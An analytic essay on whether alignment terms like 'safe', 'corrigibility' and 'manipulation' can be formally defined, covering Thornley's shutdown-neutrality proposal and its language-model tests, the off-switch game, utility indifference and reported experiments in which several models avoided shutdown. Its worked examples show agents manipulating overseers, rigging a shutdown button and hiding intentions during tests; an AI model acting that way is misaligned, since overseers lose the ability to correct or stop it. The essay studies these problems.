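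Dobbe and colleagues begin with an old puzzle about vagueness, which asks when a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes one grain at a time. One answer is that an exact number exists, though nobody knows it. Another is that nothing in the world favours one cut-off over another. A third is that "heap" means whatever a community agrees it means, so Persians and Romans might draw the line in different places. They think AI researchers have adopted the first answer for words like "safe" without noticing. Research on learning human preferences makes sense if the boundary already exists, because a machine can then find it by watching enough human behaviour. But if people have not yet agreed on a standard, the machine has nothing to find. Dobbe and colleagues call this *normative indeterminacy*, as distinct from uncertainty about a standard that exists.

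They also borrow the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of *parity*. Two options are on a par if people can compare them, but neither is better and they aren't equal. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music will probably still be torn if the law firm adds a hundred dollars to the salary. If the careers had been exactly equal, the extra money would have made law the better choice. A utility function can't represent parity, since of any two numbers either one is larger or they are the same. When the options in an AI project are on a par, Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected to deliberate, and treat dissent as useful feedback that a specification needs changing. If the dissent persists, developers should keep open the option of building nothing.

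The proposal gives more detail on how to begin such a discussion than on how to end one. It also covers only part of the alignment problem, which values a system should serve, whereas Soares's argument was mostly about "aiming". People who agreed completely about what "safe" means might still not know how to build a safe system.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, places the fault elsewhere, in specifications that nobody can revise. Spizzirri combines three problems:

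1. Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose, a gap that David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century.
2. Values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, as Isaiah Berlin argued, so no single scale can rank every outcome.
3. AI systems change the world in which people use words like "honesty", and the meanings of the words change with it.

"Transparency" illustrates the third problem. Developers might train a system to explain its reasoning clearly, using a specification that doesn't distinguish clarity from faithfulness. The system could later learn to give clear, convincing explanations that don't match its actual processing.

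Developers could respect Berlin's point by keeping several objectives separate, but the system must still choose one action, and the objectives may have changed their meaning in the meantime. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices, and developers then train a language model to earn high scores from it. The reward model stays fixed during this last step, so the language model can find answers that score well without being good. Spizzirri argues that periodic retraining only replaces one fixed target with another. He accepts fixed specifications for limited, supervised tools. For more autonomous systems, he favours values that develop through continuing interaction with people, but admits that nobody knows whether this can work.

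The argument is weaker against specifications than it seems, because the conflict between liberty and equality is not unique to fixed objectives. Any agent that acts has to choose one option, including a thoughtful person who uses no formula. Openness is also risky, because a system that can revise how it understands its own values may revise them for the worse, and its overseers would then have no stable standard for detecting the change.

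In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Gerrit Großmann, a computer scientist in Germany, argues that alignment itself is ill defined. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Given what people knew then, the system would have looked aligned. If transformers later did severe harm, someone judging by consequences could call the same system misaligned. Judging by human values is no easier, because people disagree about them, reveal them only partly through their behaviour, and may change them because of the AI. Even a narrow task can require value judgments. To remove gender bias from a model of word meanings in 2016, researchers had to decide which associations were stereotypes. They cut the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female".

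Großmann recommends fixing the target in advance and testing the system against it, to avoid judging with hindsight. This calls for a more exact definition, which defenders of deconfusion would welcome. His argument is much stronger against a single, permanent target for everyone than against defining targets for particular purposes.

### Learning concepts without defining them

A separate objection is that definitions aren't needed. Children learn to be kind without a formula for kindness, and language models learn from text how people use words like "harm" and "honest".

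The best statement of this view is in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 description of the character it wants for its Claude models, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. *Claude's Constitution* says ethics doesn't have to start by settling the definition of "goodness" or "virtue", since people use these words, argue about what they mean and test them against particular cases all at the same time. When the document uses an ethical word without explanation, the word has its normal meaning in that context, and Anthropic doesn't want Claude to delay decisions to clarify it further.

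They also give a practical reason to prefer judgment to rules. If developers train a model to always recommend professional help when a user discusses emotions, even when this doesn't serve the user, the model could learn the broader lesson that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

Yet Askell and Carlsmith keep a short list of absolute prohibitions, including one on giving serious help to a bioweapons attack. They accept that rigid rules will sometimes give the wrong answer, because they value predictability more where mistakes would be gravest. The prohibitions are in ordinary English, so they don't show that mathematics is needed. But they do draw sharp lines where errors would be catastrophic, and Soares had those cases in mind when he asked for precision.

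Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) adds evidence from GPT-4 that specifying what people value is less difficult than MIRI's researchers had long said. In a 2017 talk, Soares illustrated the difficulty with the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, because its objective omitted everything else Mickey cared about. Barnett replied that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and generally did what users meant. He argued that a programmer could soon ask such a model how good an outcome was and use the answer as a value function. He claimed only that people now had a usable description of human values, not that GPT-4 cared about them.

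Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The hard part, he said, was shaping what the system itself prefers. He added that the concepts he would most want it to have, such as corrigibility, are not part of everyday human life, so a model can't learn them from the example of people who have those values. Another commenter objected that models can learn corrigibility from what people write about it. That may be true, but most of those writers are still arguing about what corrigibility is, and a model that learns from them could pick up their confusion. The case for deconfusion is therefore stronger for "corrigibility" than for "kindness".

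The more serious doubt is whether a learned concept will remain reliable under strong optimization. In 2023 experiments by Gao and colleagues, which Großmann cites, optimizing harder against a learned reward first improved performance on the standard the reward was meant to track, then made it worse, as Wentworth's argument predicts. The result does not show that a formal definition would have done better, and correlation, Wentworth's own example of a measure that fails, is formal. Developers may also face less of this trouble if they ask a model to use judgment instead of maximizing a score, though the training that produces the judgment usually rewards high scores too.

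Complicated values also make failures harder to recognize. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution*, a commenter points out that a refusal to cooperate is a clear sign of a fault in a system that is only supposed to follow instructions, but if the system is supposed to act on rich ethical views of its own, the refusal might be what its developers wanted. This is a reason to give the system a simpler goal, which developers could state in plain words.

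Researchers who leave "values" undefined still end up choosing a definition. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most never define "values" and rely on "preferences" instead. Training needs something to score, often which of two answers a person liked better. That person's choice then serves as the definition of a human value, although nobody has argued that it should.

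## The middle position: formalize procedures, not values

Some researchers want formal definitions but would rather not define "good" or "fair". They instead formalize what it means for an AI system to let the people in charge switch it off, defer to them when it is unsure, and stay within the job they gave it. If a system reliably accepts correction, its designers can fix mistakes in its goals once they notice them. They still have to get its acceptance of correction right the first time, but that property may be much simpler than human values.

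### What corrigibility requires

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, ask at least four things of a corrigible system:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they are broken.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

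Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to resist its programmers, rather than one that is penalized for each kind of disobedience. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. An agent that gains by misleading its programmers will still look for ways to influence them that the penalty's definition of "deception" doesn't cover.

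They test the idea on a small model. An agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One utility function scores the agent's normal work. If the programmers press the button, a second function replaces it and rewards the agent for shutting down.

The reward for shutting down is hard to choose. Suppose normal work is worth 10, shutting down is worth c, and the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5. If the agent leaves them alone, its expected utility is 5 + 0.5c. Suppose it can also talk them out of pressing the button, which lowers the probability to 0.1 but takes effort, so that its work is worth only 9. Its expected utility is then 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, which is higher whenever c is below 7.75. If the same effort could instead raise the probability to 0.9, the agent would do that whenever c is above 10.25. It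 leaves the button alone only between those values, and the range shrinks towards 10 as manipulation takes less effort. The right value also changes with the agent's prospects, because an agent that wins the lottery, for example, has more to lose from shutdown.

Setting the reward too high is dangerous because an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm to make the programmers press it. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) nevertheless defend giving AI systems the goal of shutting down. They argue that shutdown is easier to define than the alternatives, and that a system that learned to escape human control would switch itself off instead of hurting anyone.

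Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors of *Corrigibility*, had proposed a way to keep the balance automatically, known as *utility indifference*. Soares and colleagues examine a variation on it, in which the agent receives a correction if someone presses the button:

f(a) = E[normal utility | not pressed, a] − E[shutdown utility | pressed, a]

Here a is the agent's first action and E is an expected value. The correction makes both cases equally valuable to the agent, so it won't sacrifice anything to influence the button. But it also won't sacrifice anything to ensure that the construction machines it programs will obey a shutdown command. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but it makes agents act as if they had false beliefs, so they take bad gambles.

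With the correction above, an agent can also gain by "managing the news". Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the correction would give the agent 10 on tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which raises its expected utility to 10.

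Soares and colleagues did not find a solution. They were not even sure what "shut down" should mean for a system halfway through constructing a building, since stopping the heavy machinery might endanger people nearby. Still, the work has the virtue Beth wanted in the rocket dialogue, because someone made a proposal definite enough for others to show exactly how it fails.

### The off-switch game

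In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an agent that treats a person's wish to switch it off as evidence that switching off would best serve its goal. They used a model called the *off-switch game* to show when this works.

A robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot wants whatever the human wants, but it doesn't know which case it is in. It has three options:

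- If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers, the human decides. A perfectly rational human who knows the action's value allows it when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone out of self-interest. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e. Deferring is then worth

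0.6 × 10(1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10)e = 6 − 10e.

Once e exceeds 0.4, this is less than 2, and the robot does better by acting. The threshold is 0.4 because the robot would be wrong that often if it acted at once, so it should defer only while the human errs less often than that. By the same reasoning, a robot that is 99 percent sure of its action should overrule anyone who errs more than 1 percent of the time. The robot therefore stops deferring as it becomes more confident, although people need the switch most when it is confident and wrong.

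*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to a robot with private information. Suppose that when a warning light is on, the robot's planned action is bad three times out of four. A rational human who sees only the light will switch the robot off. If the robot has checked and knows this is a false alarm, acting is worth 10 to both and deferring is worth nothing, so the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown. It may be right, but the human can't distinguish it from a robot that has made a mistake.

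Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on the agent's uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction and to learn what satisfies them, expecting to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would be uncertain about what satisfies people but certain that satisfaction is the goal, so it might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, start drugging people, and resist anyone who tried to stop it.

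The philosopher David Thorstad has more confidence in the idea behind the game. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he objects that a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about when agents will resist shutdown describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. Likewise, an AI urgently asked to shut down would learn that carrying on might be catastrophic, and if it cared about human preferences it would have a further reason to comply. Thorstad is right that the request matters. But his argument assumes an agent that already cares about people to some extent, and formal corrigibility was appealing because it might work on an agent that doesn't.

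### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley looks for a condition that would keep even an agent with bad goals from resisting shutdown. In *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), he proves three theorems under conditions that look innocuous. Roughly, they are:

1. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed.
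2. An agent that discriminates between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
3. An agent patient enough to be useful will pay costs now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

The theorems also narrow the search for a solution, because an agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of their conditions. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) drops *completeness*, the condition that if an agent has no preference between two options, any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. A person torn between law and music violates completeness if they are still torn after the law firm offers another hundred dollars.

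A *trajectory* is, roughly, an agent's life up to when it receives the shutdown signal. Thornley wants agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. Such an agent can prefer one ten-step trajectory to another, but it has no preference between any ten-step trajectory and any twenty-step one, however good either is. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour. The agent always chooses an option it prefers, and chooses at random if it has no preference.

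An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be alarming. But in practice it can rarely fix the length of its life. It can only change the odds, and Thornley proves that POST, with some further conditions he expects competent agents to meet, implies *Neutrality*: the agent never pays a cost to shift probability between lengths. His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

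| | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down late |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) |

Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing shutdown yields 1.2, so an ordinary maximizer resists. A neutral agent behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die. It compares the options within each column, and resisting leaves it with one fewer paperclip in both, so it allows shutdown without having been taught anything about human values.

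Some philosophers object that an agent with incomplete preferences can lose out through a series of trades. Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Neutrality also makes agents reckless. Suppose an agent wants to increase its user's bank balance. It can work for $1 and almost certainly keep running long enough to earn another $100, or steal $2 and almost certainly get shut down. It steals, because $2 is better than $1 whether it is shut down early or late. Thornley answers that people can then shut it down and retrain it to care about the law. That is an advantage over an agent that steals and resists shutdown, but it is enough only if people notice the theft and can repair the damage.

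Thorstad compares this reasoning to that of a tax dodger who thinks, "Either I'll go to jail or I won't, and in both cases I'd rather have kept the money." Such an agent ignores any good it could do in a longer life, no matter how great, so the loss in performance has no upper limit. Thornley replies that the tax dodger prefers freedom to jail, while the agent has no preference for a longer life. This clears the agent of irrationality, but its users may still want the longer life, and they bear the loss.

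### Tests of Thornley's proposal

To train an agent this way, developers place it in the same situation repeatedly and reduce its reward each time it chooses a trajectory length it has chosen before. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it does best by choosing a length at random and then doing the task as well as possible within that length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) first tested this on simple agents collecting coins in small grids. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) extended it to neural-network agents and language models.

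The language-model results in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* later turned out to be partly due to the order in which the options were listed. The paper's October 2026 update reports new experiments on four larger models, with the order randomized. After training, the models chose fairly randomly between lengths and almost always did the task well within the length they chose.

A harder test checked for Neutrality, which the researchers had not trained directly. In one question, a model is summarizing a legal case. It can spend time on a script that makes a later shutdown more likely, though its summary will score two points lower whenever shutdown comes. Its expected score still rises from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral model would never write the script. The researchers compared Thornley's method with otherwise identical training that used an ordinary reward:

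| Model | Paid to influence shutdown, ordinary reward | Paid to influence shutdown, Thornley's method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% |

All four models moved in the direction Thornley predicted. When the benefit of influencing shutdown was small, the rates fell further, by 17 to 27 percentage points, and two models dropped below half. General randomness doesn't easily explain rates below half, since it would only pull them towards half. But in the main test every model still gave something up to influence shutdown about two thirds of the time or more. Thornley's proof covers agents that meet its conditions exactly, and these models meet them only approximately. They were also answering questions about shutdown in a few sentences, which is very different from acting in the world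 with a real off switch.

### Ranking safety above the task

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single score for an agent's behaviour with five, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and doing the task. The scores are weighted so that no success at the task can make up for a failure of deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game with private information. He extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, with a limit on how often small errors in the learned scores can lead to a violation.

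Nayebi also proves that if an attacker can rewrite the agent, no general method can determine whether the altered agent will ever violate corrigibility. This follows from Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether a program will ever halt. The question about corrigibility becomes decidable if it covers only a fixed number of steps.

The positive guarantee depends on scores for truthfulness or deference that stay accurate while a capable agent optimizes against them, and Goodhart's law gives reason to doubt that learned scores will. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, acknowledges a similar problem with absolute prohibitions. Barrington's agent would rather nobody pressed its shutdown button, but it has duties not to interfere and to comply, so it doesn't need the delicate balance that utility indifference requires. The agent will still look for loopholes in its duties.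 Designers therefore have to specify them precisely, because even an infinite penalty for deception applies only to what the definition of "deception" covers.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider the whole job an AI system does, not only shutdown. They object to the common practice of using human preferences as the target of alignment. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and these preferences change with time and context. For example, a student may prefer a tutoring program that does the homework and rate it highly, though a good tutor would refuse to do it.

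"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in that role. A society could then have many AI systems with different norms, and nobody would need to combine all human values into one ranking. The proposal still has a role for mathematics. For instance, the paper suggests formal models that allow incomplete preferences, and formal logics for goals that extend over time.

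This works best for narrow roles. Parents and teachers can agree that a tutor shouldn't do the homework even if they disagree about what makes a good life. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want a general-purpose assistant to meet the ideal of a good assistant. People will ask it about abortion, medical treatment and war, so an agreement on what a good assistant does would have to settle how to handle many of the disagreements the proposal was meant to avoid. The negotiators would also have to decide who counts as having a stake, a question that fairness researchers settled without noticing, which made them "accidental kingmakers."

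### The same properties in prose

Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out much of what Soares and colleagues wanted, but in ordinary English. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may disagree openly and may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but it should not lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or try to escape their control. Askell and Carlsmith describe manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's rational agency. One warning sign they give is that Claude would be uncomfortable telling the person how it was trying to influence them.

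A description like this can cover cases that no utility function has captured. But it gives developers nothing to prove, so they have to rely on training and behavioral tests.

Some of those tests suggest that plain-language instructions can change models' behaviour considerably. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A stronger instruction, that shutdown took priority over everything else, lowered Grok 4's rate to 2 percent. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three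 leading models by also explaining how to shut down.

Much of the apparent resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions. But the same sentence worked far better on some models than on others, and nobody could have calculated the difference in advance. Only a few unsolved maths problems were at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a model would behave if it had strong reasons to keep going and could hide what it was doing.

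### Who may correct the system, and what counts as manipulation

Critics of fairness metrics complained that formulas leave out procedure, and formalizing corrigibility does not meet their objection. They were concerned with the procedures available to the people a system affects, such as a defendant's chance to challenge a risk score, whereas corrigibility protects the people who control the system. A risk score would be perfectly corrigible if its vendor could correct or shut it down at any moment, but that alone would not free a defendant who was jailed because the score wrongly labelled him dangerous.

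The formal models also assume it is clear who is entitled to give orders, referring only to "the programmers" or "the human." In practice, a thief might steal a model, an employee might secretly retrain it, or a government might seize it. Anthropic's constitution at least discusses such cases, and under it Claude should withdraw its help if the people giving instructions have taken control illegitimately. But people can easily disagree about whether a particular government's order is legitimate.

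"Manipulation" is no easier to define. In their proofs, Soares and colleagues represent it as an action that has some downside for the agent and makes the programmers less likely to press the button. They point out that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. An agent might put extra effort into making a new subsystem safe, and so reassure its programmers honestly. Thornley likewise says that avoiding shutdown by manipulating a user counts as resistance, while avoiding it by satisfying the user does not, so the definition of resistance depends partly on what people want. "Manipulation" seems to contain a moral judgment, as "discrimination" does in Hellman's account, where it means *wrongful* discrimination. Suppose an overseer is about to switch off a hospital's AI system, and the system truthfully describes the patient who will suffer most. One person will call that a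 fair warning and another emotional pressure, even if they agree on all the facts.

Thornley's proposal avoids more of this dispute than the others because it relies on an observable event. A trajectory ends when the agent receives a particular signal, and developers can record the signal without agreeing on what manipulation is. A neutral agent won't use resources to delay the signal by flattery, threats or any other means. It may still flatter its users if that helps with its task, so the proposal does not solve manipulation in general. Someone must also decide who may send the signal, but legislators and courts can debate that and later change their answer without redefining anything inside the machine.

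## Are alignment terms contested or only unclear?

Critics of formal definitions expect alignment terms to be contested, like "fair", while defenders hope they are only unclear, as "computable" once was. Each side may be right about different terms, so it helps to have a way to tell which terms are contested and which are only unclear.

### Gallie's conditions

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a championship in a game similar to skittles, with no scores or judges. The champions are whichever team plays best, and each team's supporters insist that theirs does. One team relies on speed and another on direction. Every throw needs some of both, but no rule fixes how much each should count.

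Gallie gave seven conditions for a concept to be essentially contested in this way:

1. It is a term of praise for some achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
4. What counts as the achievement may change with circumstances, in ways nobody can predict.
5. Each party knows that others dispute its use of the word, and has some grasp of their reasons.
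6. All the parties trace the concept back to an original example whose authority they accept, such as an admired early team or a long tradition.
7. It is plausible that the competition between them keeps the original achievement alive and develops it.

Gallie added the last two conditions because people can also argue endlessly when they confuse two concepts that share a word. He called such concepts "radically confused". For example, if one team only wants to bowl fast and another only wants to bowl straight, they are playing different games and have nothing to argue about.

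Fairness meets most of Gallie's conditions. Calling something fair praises it, and fairness has several parts that people can weigh differently. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica gave more weight to equal error rates and Northpointe to equal accuracy. Both could appeal to the same tradition of opposing racial discrimination. Gallie found a similar split in "social justice", between giving people what they have earned and making sure that everyone who cooperates can live decently. It is less clear that fairness meets the seventh condition. The dispute taught researchers a lot about risk scores, but Gallie warned that a contest can do more harm than good, and defendants bear much of the harm from this one.

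"Alignment" does not clearly meet the sixth condition, because there is no aligned system that everyone who uses the term admires but interprets differently. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 among people worried about very advanced AI, and other researchers then adopted it for their own concerns. These groups therefore seem to be using one word for different concepts rather than disputing a shared one.

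"Shutdown" fails the first condition, because saying that a system has shut down does not praise it. Soares and colleagues were unsure what the word should mean for a system halfway through a building job, but engineers can choose a definition in a specification and change it if it works badly.

Gallie thought people could still reason about contested concepts. In his example, a fine display by one team's fast bowlers may convert a wavering supporter of another team, and that team's loyal supporters may still recognize that the display counts against their side. He hoped that people who saw a concept as contested would value their rivals as permanent critics. He admitted that they might instead give up on persuasion and try to crush their opponents.

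### Carnap's remedy and Strawson's objection

For concepts that are only unclear, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap recommended *explication*, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that serves some purpose better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, gives four criteria for a good replacement:

- **Similarity:** people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old concept.
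- **Exactness:** it has clear rules of use.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps people state general laws or prove theorems.
- **Simplicity:** it is as simple as the other criteria allow.

A replacement concept doesn't have to match the original perfectly. People once counted whales as fish, and biologists stopped because a concept that excluded whales was more useful to them. No single replacement is correct, since different purposes may call for different ones.

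Carnap's work on "confirmation" is a good example. Scientists sometimes mean that evidence E makes a hypothesis H likely, and sometimes only that it makes H likelier than before:

- absolute confirmation: P(H | E) > t, where t is some chosen threshold
- incremental confirmation: P(H | E) > P(H)

A blood test that raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1 to 20 percent confirms the diagnosis incrementally, but not absolutely if the threshold is 90 percent. In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap's distinction between the two kinds of confirmation removes the paradox, because some of those assumptions are about absolute confirmation and others are about incremental confirmation.

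In 1963 P. F. Strawson objected that someone who answers a philosophical question by replacing its concepts has only changed the subject. He compared this to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, explains the argument with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems mistaken, but nothing can be both warm and cold, so it seems the plate can't really be either. If we talk only about temperature, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer will show that one of them misjudged it. But we still don't know where the original reasoning about warmth went wrong.

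Carnap replied to Strawson that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes but too crude for some. He argued that nobody accuses a bacteriologist who cuts samples with a microtome, a precise slicing instrument, of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, finds this reply inadequate because the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives, whereas Strawson's philosopher does have a question about ordinary language.

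Maher replies that explication can help with the original question in three ways. Trying to state the question exactly may reveal that it was incomplete. If the new concept has matched the old one in other cases, a result about the new concept is evidence about the old. Someone can also translate a proof about the new concept back into ordinary words and see whether it still seems sound. Pinder accepts that such arguments can work, but points out that they require people to keep using the old concept alongside the new one. Strawson's objection therefore still applies when the new concept completely replaces the old one.

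This objection is very close to the complaint about the formalism trap. A defendant who asks whether a risk score treated her fairly means "fairly" in the ordinary sense. If the vendor has redefined "fair" as "having equal error rates", its answer doesn't address her question. An engineer who wants a machine to stop when it receives a signal has a specific technical purpose, and can choose whatever definition of "stop" works best for that purpose.

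### A test for sorting terms

A word is contested if people would still disagree about how to use it even if they knew all the relevant facts, including the consequences of adopting each definition. Any single definition of such a word favours somebody. If knowing the facts would end the disagreement, the word was unclear or people lacked information, and better concepts or more research could help. They might also find that they had been talking about different things, in which case they need a separate word for each.

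Nobody can carry out this test completely, but some disputes approximate it. ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures could both be correct, and people who accepted both could still disagree about which kind of equality mattered more.

Many alignment terms give a mixed result:

| Term | What the facts could settle | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | How well a given goal predicts what the system does | Which possible goals to check |
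| Shutdown | Whether the system stopped | Who may order it to stop |
| Deception | Whether the system tried to create a false belief | Whether a misleading silence counts |
| Corrigibility | Whether the system resists correction | Who counts as a legitimate overseer, and what counts as manipulating them |
| Safety | How likely each kind of harm is | How much risk is acceptable, and to whom |
| Manipulation | What the system did and how it affected people | Whether the influence was wrongful |

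"Manipulation" is the most clearly contested of the six, because its ordinary meaning includes a judgment that something is wrong. It doesn't meet Gallie's first condition, which requires a term of praise, but people can dispute a term of blame in much the same way.

"Safety" combines a factual question with a moral one. Suppose two experts agree that a medical system will prevent ten deaths a year and cause one. One may call it safe because fewer people die, while the other may refuse to because the person it kills would otherwise have lived. More data won't settle their disagreement, but the developers can still estimate the risks and let a public body decide which are acceptable.

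"Corrigibility" is mixed because its definition contains other words from the table. Of the four requirements that Soares and colleagues set, whether a system tolerates shutdown and repairs safety measures is largely a factual matter, but the requirement not to manipulate the programmers contains the contested word "manipulate". A theorem could therefore cover much of corrigibility and still leave out a part that people care about.

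The remaining dispute about "shutdown" is over who may order one. That makes "shutdown" a good term to formalize, as long as nobody treats the definition as an answer to that question.

The test is less reliable when people can't describe the consequences neutrally. Someone who asks whether a chatbot's advice "harmed" a user is already making the kind of judgment the test was meant to isolate. People may also change their values as they learn more, so the test is better at identifying the factual part of a dispute than at proving that the rest is permanent.

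### Competing ideals of alignment

The term "alignment" itself is mostly just underspecified. Jha and colleagues point out that alignment is a relation, so anyone who uses the term should be able to say what they want to align and with what. Researchers who want AI to do its tasks reliably compare its measurable behaviour with its developers' intentions. Those who want to prevent social harm judge the system in its social setting, against a moral standard that its developers may not share. Researchers worried about an AI takeover focus on what a much more capable future system would try to bring about.

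Jha and colleagues use two distinctions to explain why these aims can conflict. The first is between harms caused by a system's competence and harms caused by its incompetence. A takeover would require a very capable system, whereas predictive policing software can do harm by learning crude associations from biased records. Giving a chatbot better access to the facts might stop it from encouraging users' pseudoscientific theories, but it could also make the chatbot more aware of its own situation, and so better at hiding its abilities during a safety test.

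The second distinction is between giving a system the properties people want and keeping out the ones they don't. In logic, "everything it does is something we want" is equivalent to "it does nothing we don't want". In practice, developers can check whether a model solves a set of maths problems much more easily than they can check for every way it might go wrong. For example, if they trained a model until its written reasoning contained nothing objectionable, it would look better on that measure but might only have learned to hide its intentions.

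Jha and colleagues go too far when they compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", which nothing can be at once. A treatment may help the heart and damage the liver, but a person can still have a healthy heart and liver. Similarly, one AI system could in principle be reliable, socially beneficial and uninterested in taking over. The examples show only that researchers may have to choose between methods or priorities.

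Some of the disagreement is also factual. Jha and colleagues infer that researchers who give AI takeover low priority must find it implausible, since almost nobody wants one. But someone could think a takeover possible and still care more about the people whom existing systems are harming. Experiments could settle some of the other questions. For example, Jha and colleagues suggest asking how much reducing a model's false statements also improves its ability to scheme.

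They advise researchers to state which system they are aligning and with what standard, and to use narrower names, such as "preference alignment", for the substitutes they study in current models. They also want researchers to acknowledge differences in method and to distinguish the social outcomes they hope for from the model properties they are testing. They suggest that conferences have separate tracks and reviewers for the different kinds of work.

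Policymakers need the same clarity. The EU's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without separating the three ideals, so an auditor might test whether a model can copy itself when the concern was demographic bias. More precise terms would prevent that mistake but would not settle which social trends are harmful.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Whether a system has goals looks like a question that mathematics could clarify. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, and it measures how much doing so helps.

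In their main example, a mouse smells cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and moves one way or the other. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80 percent of the time. The calculation has four steps:

1. Draw a causal influence diagram, a graph of the mouse's decision, its possible outcomes and their utility. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1.
2. For each level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it pursues cheese. The probability of moving towards the cheese is then e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where a higher β means a more effective cheese-seeker.
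3. Choose the β that best predicts what the mouse does. For 80 percent, this is ln 2, or about 0.69.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a prediction made by tossing a coin.

Measuring accuracy by the average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move, we get

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

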